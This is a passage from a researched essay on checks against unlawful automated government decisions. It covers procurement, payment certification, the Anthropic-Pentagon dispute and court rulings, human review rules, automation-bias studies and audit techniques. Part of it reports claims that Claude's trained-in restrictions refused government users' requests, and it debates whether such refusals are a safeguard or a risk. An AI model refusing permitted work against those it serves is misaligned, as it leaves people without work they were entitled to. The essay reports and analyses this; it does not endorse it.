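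A major change to a system can require a new review, but changing the limit on time abroad from eight weeks to four probably would not. At the Pentagon, cloud companies and officials test every new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. Tests like these would somewhat delay a government that wanted to replace a model that refused its orders, but the government might be able to rewrite the model's instructions without any delay.

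Legal clearance depends more on custom. No general statute requires a lawyer to approve every executive action, but agency rules often require legal approval, and officials want a legal opinion to protect themselves. In February 2025 Trump ordered all executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. Agency lawyers can still raise doubts before either has given an interpretation, but they cannot officially act on a different view afterwards. Even a warning that nobody contradicts may achieve little, as the government lawyers who questioned Robodebt in 2014 found.

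### The official who may have to repay the money

Before the Treasury pays a federal bill, a certifying officer at the agency that owes the money must vouch for the facts, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. If the payment proves illegal or incorrect, the officer may have to repay it personally. An officer with doubts can ask the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a decision before certifying the payment. GAO can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not reasonably have discovered the error.

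Officers are harder to pressure into signing when they are personally liable. Suppose a political appointee wants an officer to certify a doubtful payment of $2 million, and the officer sees a 5% chance of having to repay it. The expected loss is $100,000, and the worst case is bankruptcy. The officer may refuse even if threatened with dismissal. A superior's order does not by itself remove the liability, whereas in Britain a formal direction to a permanent secretary transfers responsibility to the minister.

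Replacing the officer doesn't solve the appointee's problem either, because the replacement faces the same liability, even if he or she supports the policy.

However, certifying officers are liable only for money that goes out, and nobody has to personally compensate a claimant whose benefit is wrongly stopped. The rule would not help people who lose a disability benefit, and it could encourage officers to leave doubtful claimants unpaid. Certification did give David Lebryk his legal argument at the Treasury, because another agency had already certified the foreign aid payments.

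Automation makes officers' liability less of a check on each payment. Social Security makes roughly 70 million payments a month, too many for officers to examine individually. GAO accepts that officers may rely on an automated system if the agency has adequate controls and tests them, and the law lets agencies check some payments by sampling. In practice, the officer vouches for the system rather than for each payment. A new system or a failed test gives the officer a reason to object, but a single rule that changes overnight may go unnoticed. Officers also have less to fear, since relying on a tested system is a good defence.

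An AI agent that certified payments for an agency would have no savings to lose, so liability would deter improper payments only if the law still held a named person responsible for what the agent approved.

### How policy moves into contracts

Normally, only a contracting officer can commit a federal agency to a contract, and the officer must first check that the purchase meets the legal requirements. The law generally requires competition, which can take months. If a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in time, the contract normally stops for up to 100 days while GAO decides. Agency leaders can override that pause in urgent circumstances. They can also skip full competition on grounds such as urgency or national security, or order the software through an existing contract.

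Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that as agencies hand more decisions to AI, the important policy question becomes how they configure and deploy it. Agencies decide this mainly through procurement. Regulations usually require public notice and comment, and career officials do most of the work on them. Political officials can dominate procurement much more easily, and the public has less chance to see or influence the result.

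In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A single memorandum set the department's policy on how far a supplier could limit the use of AI. It avoided the rulemaking process, where Bellodi and colleagues found that career officials measurably slowed presidents down.

Procurement involves career officials, and competitors' protests can delay a contract for longer than most caseworkers could delay an order. But a losing bidder wants the contract and has little reason to object to what the system will do, and the people whose benefits the system will decide have no right to protest the award.

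Agencies can also acquire a model without buying it from its developer. Goodwin and Salem note that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have built Claude into products the government already uses. This makes it easier for agencies to start using the model for a new purpose, but harder to remove the supplier, because officials may not know which systems depend on the model.

### Anthropic's two limits

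US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

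On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

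On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to separate court cases. This power is rarely used, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains, and the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through its ordinary contracts instead.

### Conflicting rulings

One statute, section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems and defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence.

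Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked this designation and the related orders in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written on the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. The record did not show what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. On 4 March, after the designation, the memo's author emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a contract.

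The other statute, section 4713, covers risks from "any person", without using the word "adversary". It normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but an agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security reason. Challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation. As a result, MeriTalk reported, other agencies could keep using Claude while the Pentagon excluded it from its contracts.

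On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. It rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

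The two courts also read the same events differently. Lin traced the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, a problem Anthropic had helped fix. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but the record showed no attempt to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

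On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

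### Is a supplier's refusal a security risk or a safeguard?

The government mainly argues that a military cannot depend on a tool whose maker may limit lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to this uncertainty. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

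A supplier's ability to interfere with a model depends on whether the model is already running on the government's systems. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems, and could not technically enforce its two limits. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. The Pentagon tests each new model, which reduces that risk but cannot eliminate it, because a model may behave differently in situations that nobody tested. The same is true of other developers' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect.

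Goodwin and Salem object from the other side that the public should not have to rely on a company's resolve where there ought to be a law. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers, who could change the company's policy. A company could also block a legitimate programme, and its refusal covers only its own products. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

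The government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. If fear of exclusion cut each company's chance of refusing to 20%, all five would refuse about 0.03% of the time. The designation may therefore matter more for its effect on other companies than for the loss of Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which would have ended the disagreement without punishing anyone for it.

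Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for them. They point to a 2018 law that restricts purchases from certain Chinese companies. A statute would bind every supplier and survive a change of management, but officials, courts or Congress would still have to enforce it.

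### Which approvals can stop an order?

Procurement, data-sharing rules and sign-off differ in how easily leaders can avoid them, whether an official can use them to resist an order without admitting it, and whether they apply to each action or only to a new system.

| Approval | How leaders can avoid it | Can an official resist deniably? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-matching agreement | Use an exemption, appeal to the budget office or make the requester an employee | Yes, since drafting and review are slow anyway | A new match; its notice rule also delays each benefit cut |
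| Security authorisation | Accept the risk, replace the official or use an authorised system | Yes, by asking for more tests | A new system or major change |
| Legal clearance | Obtain a ruling from the attorney general | Yes, until that ruling arrives | Any action sent for review |
| Payment certification | Rely on certification of the whole system | Rarely needed, since the officer can refuse openly | A payment going out |
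| Purchase | Use an existing contract or an urgency exception | Yes, through ordinary procurement delays | A new product or service |
| Supplier's consent | Choose another supplier | No, since the terms are explicit | New uses of one supplier's product |

Agencies need most of these approvals to start something and far fewer to stop it. Anthropic's security vetting took 18 months, but the federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model the next day, a Saturday. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models. Lin later found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully, but none of the usual approvals had slowed them.

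The same imbalance affects a benefits system that is already running. Suppose a new administration cuts the limit on time abroad from eight weeks to four. The existing matching agreement may already cover the data, and the system is already authorised and under contract. Certifying officers vouch only for the payments that still go out. Agency lawyers might object, and the matching law still entitles claimants to verification and notice. If the agency ignores those duties, claimants may not learn of the decision until their payments stop.

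## Do human review requirements put a person back in the way?

An agency that has its data, contract and approvals may still have to have a person review its software's decisions. Canada, the European Union, Britain and the US federal government all have rules on human review, which can happen before or after a decision takes effect. The rules differ in whether the review comes early enough to delay a decision, who may override the software, and how easily an agency can decide that the rule does not apply.

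### Canada's impact levels

Canada ties human review to a score. Before a federal department starts using an automated decision system, it must complete a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk answers can add up to 169 points. The department's score, as a percentage of that maximum, puts the system at one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%, little or no impact), Level II (up to 50%), Level III (up to 75%) or Level IV (above 75%, very high impact).

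The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let systems at Levels I and II decide without direct human involvement but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also required approval from the department's top official for a Level III system and from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, for a Level IV system. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the human decision at the upper two levels and proposed letting staff override the software at every level.

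At Levels III and IV, a person must decide each case. But the senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the questionnaire, and good risk management can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for reducing risk, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the disability benefit system from the earlier example scores 95 out of 169, or 56%, which is Level III. With the deduction, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. A department that consults widely and sets up a good appeals process may therefore no longer need a person to decide each case.

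The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer.

Some decisions fall outside the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems as exclusions, although it encourages departments to follow the directive as far as they can in national security work. It also excludes software that applies "straightforward criteria as defined in laws or regulations", such as a minimum age of 18. A minister who wrote the eight-week limit on time abroad into a regulation could argue that the software only counts days. The counterargument is that matching border records to benefit records takes judgment, and the guide covers systems that match data for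 an officer.

The guide is stricter about later changes than most of the approvals US agencies need. A system from before April 2020 comes under the directive if the department changes which clients it affects, and a newer one needs a new assessment after a significant change. Cutting the limit from eight weeks to four would affect many more people, so it might count as such a change, but the department also decides whether it does.

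The directive is also government policy, not an act of Parliament. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, contrasts the "soft law" of Canada, Britain and Singapore with the EU's binding rules and expects courts to fill some of the gaps. The directive can restrain a department that acts alone, but it protects much less against an order from the cabinet, whose members approve the highest-impact systems and can rewrite the directive.

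### The European right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a disability benefit has such effects.

Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate the decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. The third exception matters most for governments, because a legislature can pass such a law for a whole benefits system. Under the other two, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The review then usually happens after the decision and only for people who ask. The GDPR does not cover national security, and police forces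 have separate rules.

An agency can also stay outside Article 22 by having an official approve each result, because the software then no longer decides alone. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils, points out that human review both determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is one of the protections people get if it does. LOTI warns that the review must be more than a token gesture.

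The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said that its own staff had decided, and Article 22 would not have protected the woman against either company.

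Governments often divide work in the same way. If a border agency scores travellers and a benefits office nearly always stops payments to those with high scores, the ruling suggests that the scoring already counts as the decision. Whether the ruling applies depends on how officials use the score, which claimants can rarely see. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on what human intervention must involve. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out.

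### Britain's looser version

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it from 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the data protection regulator described the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

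A British minister could therefore run the benefit cut overnight and offer human review afterwards, as long as existing law allowed the cut and the decisions did not rely on health data. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase also used in the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for them. The executive could help define the check on its own decisions this way, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

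### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates a system's design as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee while in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends (European Commission, *Article 14*).

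The stop button is unusual because it affects every case at once, so an overseer who pressed it could block a whole policy for a while. But the agency that runs the system appoints the overseer and can replace them, and Article 14 does not protect an overseer who stops the system for a reason the agency dislikes.

The high-risk list covers many public uses, including decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and some uses in policing, migration, asylum and the courts. Military and national security systems are exempt. Ordinary software that only applies rules written by people is also exempt, because it doesn't meet the act's definition of AI. A program that stops payments after 56 days abroad would probably fall outside Article 14, even if it did more harm than an AI system the article covers. An AI system on the list can also be exempt if it only performs a narrow or preparatory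 task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The developer is the first to assess whether this exemption applies.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply to most public uses from 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. The date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*).

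### The US memorandum and the hiring tools

M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. It replaced a 2024 memorandum and gave agencies another year to put the minimum safeguards in place, as The Regulatory Review noted. National security systems are exempt.

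As the federal inventory showed, an agency can overturn the presumption that a use is high-impact by finding that AI is not "a principal basis" for the decision. An official must then explain the finding in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. If the use remains high-impact, that officer can waive individual safeguards. Nobody outside the agency has to agree to either step.

In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that several common hiring tools, including some that screen résumés or score candidates, are generally not high-impact (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the decision is based on the official's judgment rather than the AI's output.

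Under the memo, an official who approves a recommendation without checking the underlying application has made the AI a principal basis for the decision, and the agency must then apply the safeguards. Recording a reason that merely repeats the AI's explanation does not change this. For résumé screening, the official must consider the entire application and be able to reach the same result from the original documents.

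That is a demanding test, and it conflicts with the reason for buying the tool. Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI partly to cut the average hiring time to 80 days. An AI summary saves time mainly because the official doesn't have to read everything it summarises, so the tool saves little if officials still read every application in full. If they stop, the agency should reclassify the tool as high-impact, and the agency is responsible for noticing when that happens. The memo supplies model wording for finding that a tool is not high-impact. It creates no right that a rejected applicant could enforce in court.

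OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the clearer instructions were mostly welcome, but he objected that a tool can heavily influence who gets a job and still avoid the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

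Here, as under Article 22, an agency can use human review to show that a rule about human review does not apply. Applicants may lose little if the review is careful, but if it is hurried, they lose the testing and monitoring that might have revealed the problem.

| Rule | When does review happen? | Who may override? | Main exemptions | How could an agency classify its way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
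| Canada's directive | Before effect at Levels III and IV | The official who makes the final decision | Revenue Agency, armed forces, national security, simple legal criteria | Score the system at Level II |
| GDPR Article 22 | Usually afterwards, on request | A person with authority to change the decision | National security, separate rules for police | Have an official approve each result |
| UK rules since 2026 | Usually afterwards, on request | A person with authority to change the decision | National security, separate rules for police | Show "meaningful" involvement |
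| EU AI Act, Article 14 | During use, from December 2027 | Overseers whom the agency appoints | Military, national security, ordinary rule-based software | Call the AI's task preparatory |
| US M-25-21 | The agency decides | Staff whom the agency chooses | National security systems | Find that AI is not a principal basis, or obtain a waiver |

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms easier to justify and by letting agencies and vendors blame the person who reviewed the output. Green would instead require an agency to prove, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and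 that people can oversee it in the proposed way.

Experiments support part of this criticism. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

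Experts make such errors too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
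| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed nearly equally when the machine's suggestions were good, so an agency that measured only ordinary performance might see no reason to pay for experienced reviewers. Experienced reviewers did better than the others when the machine was wrong, but even they missed more than half of those cases.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more often than a human expert's. In three Dutch experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants, some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others received the same prediction from a human expert. The results are still compatible with the flight experiment, which compared people who had an aid with people who had none. People may defer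 to advice in general. If so, an algorithm is no worse than a respected colleague, except that it can give the same bad advice in thousands of cases.

Reviewers can also catch software errors in real work. Software at a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania displayed some wrong risk scores because of a fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with information from the calls, which a reviewer who sees only the software's summary cannot do.

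More accurate software may make review harder. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post that draws on Mosier and Skitka's work, explains that accuracy builds trust, and that people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails. A reviewer who finds one mistake in every ten files has a reason to keep looking, but after 500 correct files in a row it is much harder to read the next one carefully. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* warns that when an AI agent carries out a whole process, reviewers may also struggle to oversee it and to prove that their intervention was meaningful.

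### The 2% override rate at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs used software to suggest how disabled a veteran was, which affects the size of the benefit. Human raters could override the suggestion. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that they did so in less than 2% of 1.4 million rating decisions in 2014. Managers who wanted faster approvals pressed raters to accept the software's results. The system flagged each override to a supervisor, who then had to deal with any complaint from the veteran.

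Raters therefore had good reason to agree with the software. But a low override rate alone does not show that they were approving its suggestions without checking them, because the right rate depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 cases and correctly override 200, a rate of 2%. In the first office the software made 210 mistakes, so the reviewers caught 95% of them. In the second it made 2,000, so they caught 10%.

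Reviewers may also correct a file before the software produces its result, and those corrections never appear as overrides. A high override rate can also be a bad sign, because some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. To tell the difference, an agency could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, or slip some files with known errors into the queue.

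Bailey reports that the Veterans Affairs software could not detect when veterans exaggerated their ailments and consistently awarded more than human raters had, which is some evidence that it was wrong. If those awards were too generous, raters missed many errors in the veterans' favour. They had little reason to look for these errors because veterans were unlikely to complain about receiving too much. When software wrongly stops benefits, claimants have a strong reason to complain, but usually only after losing the money.

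### Minutes per case

A reviewer needs enough time to find an error. Suppose an automated system proposes to stop benefits for 5,000 people, and one official reviews the cases for seven and a half hours a day.

| Time per case | Cases per day | Working days to finish 5,000 | Reviewers needed to finish in 10 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 | 333 | 34 |
| 10 minutes | 45 | 111 | 12 |
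| 2 minutes | 225 | 22 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | 900 | 6 | 1 |

An official can read a name and a number of days and click a button in 30 seconds. Finding out that an airline cancelled a claimant's return flight takes at least a phone call. If a manager gives one official ten days for all 5,000 cases, each case gets 54 seconds, and the manager has in effect decided that nobody will make those calls.

A shortage of reviewers delays benefit cuts if a person has to approve them first, but delays the remedy if review comes afterwards. One official reviewing 5,000 cases at ten minutes each needs 111 working days. If the official has to decide before payments stop, most claimants keep their money for months. If the review comes afterwards, all 5,000 people lose their benefits on the first day, and if they all ask for a review, the last of them waits the full 111 days for an answer.

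Many agencies are losing the staff to do either, which is why Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. Will reports that the department also lacked contract support. Under Rojas's alternative, AI agents would do the work and then report back, so people would be involved after the agents act rather than before. The network monitoring he wanted might catch an agent that connects to the wrong database, but it would not catch one that has proper access and rejects an application for a bad reason.

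Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection adviser who defended human involvement at the same event, was mainly worried about security. He compared careless use of AI to handing a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences". But holding someone responsible doesn't provide the staff to carry out reviews. Agencies could also use staff shortages as a legal argument against human review. Kupor's model wording for a waiver includes the ground that a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an agency with an enormous backlog might make that claim about human review.

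### Correcting a case and rejecting a policy

Even a reviewer with plenty of time has limited authority. In the disability benefit example, the official can find errors under the rule, such as the border agency confusing two people with the same name, or a claimant having been abroad for 50 days rather than 60. But if the claimant really was abroad for 60 days, the correct decision under the rule is to stop the payment, even if the minister chose the rule to punish an ethnic minority.

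Review rules of this kind therefore work best against accidental errors. When a system accurately carries out an abusive policy, the reviewer has no errors to correct. If the policy is unlawful, as with Robodebt's averaging of incomes, every file contains the error, and a reviewer who applies the policy faithfully will confirm every decision.

A single reviewer, like a single caseworker, is also a poor clearance point, because one person's refusal holds up only a share of the cases. If one of ten reviewers refuses to stop any payments, 500 of the 5,000 claimants keep their money until a manager reassigns the files. The manager can easily spot the refusal, because the software counts overrides and the other nine reviewers have hardly any.

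Some officials can reject a whole project and so stop a system for everyone, which no case reviewer can do. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility that could veto projects. Project teams often had to redesign their plans to get approval, and some reduced a project's scope before asking for it.

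But these units get involved when there is something new, such as a project or a type of data, and generally don't keep watching a system after they approve it. They also judge a plan by their own specialism. A data protection officer can object that an agency has no legal basis for using border records, but not that the benefit cut is cruel. Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents would overwhelm this arrangement because they act too often for a separate unit to approve each action. They want operational staff to do more of the oversight, although the officials they interviewed described those staff as overloaded and short of digital skills. The study used six interviews in one country, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

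### When could review slow an unlawful order?

Case review can still obstruct an unlawful order if it happens before the order takes effect in a case, and if that case stays unchanged until someone decides it. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV meets the first condition. Similarly, the US data-matching law requires agencies to verify a match and notify the claimant before cutting a benefit. A right to request human review afterwards does not delay the order's effect.

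Reviewers must also be able to check the legal basis for an action as well as the facts. When US immigration officials terminated students' records in 2025, a reviewer who checked only whether each student matched the hit in the crime database would have approved nearly all of the terminations. A reviewer who had to write down the legal ground for each one would have struggled to find a ground for Akshar Patel, whose charge had been dismissed. But officials did look at those cases and terminated the records anyway, so requiring reviewers to state a ground helps only if they can refuse when they don't find one.

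A duty to review before acting can also help people in court. If an agency skips the review for all 5,000 claimants, they share one complaint, and a judge can settle it for the whole group without examining anyone's travel history. This works much better when the duty comes from a law such as the GDPR than when it comes from an internal memorandum that gives the public no enforceable rights.

Reviewers can also be witnesses. Someone who reads a few hundred files may notice that nearly all the claimants have surnames from the same region, a pattern no one could see in a single file. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 2% chance of reporting this to a journalist or an inspector, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. That is far below the 76% for a group of 70, but higher than for a batch job started by one technician.

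The time that review takes is likely to have the biggest effect. Ten reviewers who spend 45 minutes on each file get through 100 files a day, as the ten officers did in the earlier example. A court order after 14 working days would again come in time for at least 3,600 of the 5,000 claimants. If managers cut the time to five minutes a file, the same ten people would finish all 5,000 in under six days, before the court ruled.

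## Is automated government easier for outsiders to audit?

Reviewers inside an agency work for the people whose decisions they check, and they usually have to accept the agency's rules. Outside auditors, judges, legislators and journalists can also question the rules themselves, if they can find out what the rules were and how the agency applied them. Software may give them better evidence than a paper office did. An article on an LSE blog argues that a computer system's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, because people can inspect how a program works.

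In the disability benefit example, an auditor, like a minister, can look up the rule in the program instead of studying the habits of several thousand caseworkers.

An auditor can also check every case instead of a sample. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claimants and wrongly cuts off 50 of them, all from one ethnic minority. A random sample of 500 files has a 22% chance of including at least one of the 50. A search of the whole database can find them all, if the database holds the right information and the auditor thinks to look for the pattern.

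### How auditors test software

Auditors often start with the audit log, the record of who or what did what in a system, and when. From a good log they might learn that an engineer cut the limit from 56 days to 28 at 6 p.m., that the program stopped 5,000 payments at 2 a.m., and that nobody approved the change in between. But a log contains only the events its designers chose to record.

In a replay, the auditor runs the original data through the same version of the program and compares the results with the original ones. If 4,990 of the 5,000 results match, someone may have altered the other ten by hand. This works only if the agency kept the program, its settings and the data as they were on the night of the original run.

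Language models are harder to replay because they can answer the same question differently each time, and a supplier may have withdrawn the version the agency used. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, a single "no" on replay does not show that someone falsified the original answer, so the auditor has to ask many times. Officials can exploit the same variation by repeating a question until they get the answer they want and saving only that one.

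Auditors can also test matched cases, which differ in only one detail, such as the claimant's nationality, to see whether that detail changes the result. This test doesn't require access to the code, so it works even when a supplier keeps its model secret, but it detects only the kinds of bias the auditor thinks to test for.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes the limits of auditing a program by reading its code or testing it. No general method can predict what every program will do from its code. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, so a program could pass every test and still behave differently on one particular date. Kroll and colleagues therefore want governments to design systems that produce evidence about their own decisions. A talk with the same title adds that overseers rarely, if ever, review real decisions for correctness or fairness.

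### Proving that an agency fixed its rule in advance

One form of evidence is a cryptographic commitment, which lets an agency prove later that it had already chosen a rule, without revealing the rule at the time. The agency adds a long random number to the text of the rule and runs both through a public formula that produces a short code. It publishes the code before making any decisions. In a dispute, it gives the rule and the random number to a judge, who repeats the calculation. If the agency has changed even one character of the rule, the codes will not match.

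The random number stops an outsider from finding the limit by calculating the codes for 56 days, 28 days and so on until one matches.

A second technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the agency show that a decision followed from the committed rule and a person's data without revealing either. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines the two techniques to build audit logs that the public can check. A claimant could then confirm that the agency decided her case under the same rule as everyone else's, even if she was not allowed to see it.

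Researchers have proposed similar methods for secret government work. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to surveillance actions and prove they had behaved consistently, without alerting the suspects. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where the rules are also secret, and its design prevents officials from backdating records.

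These proofs establish that an agency applied a rule consistently, but the rule may still be illegal or cruel. For example, an agency could have proved that it applied Robodebt's income averaging the same way to everyone. The proofs also don't show that the data are true, so a system could follow its rule correctly and still stop payments to a living person whom someone had recorded as dead. A government that wants to hide what it is doing has no reason to publish a commitment unless the law requires one.

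### The humanities grants

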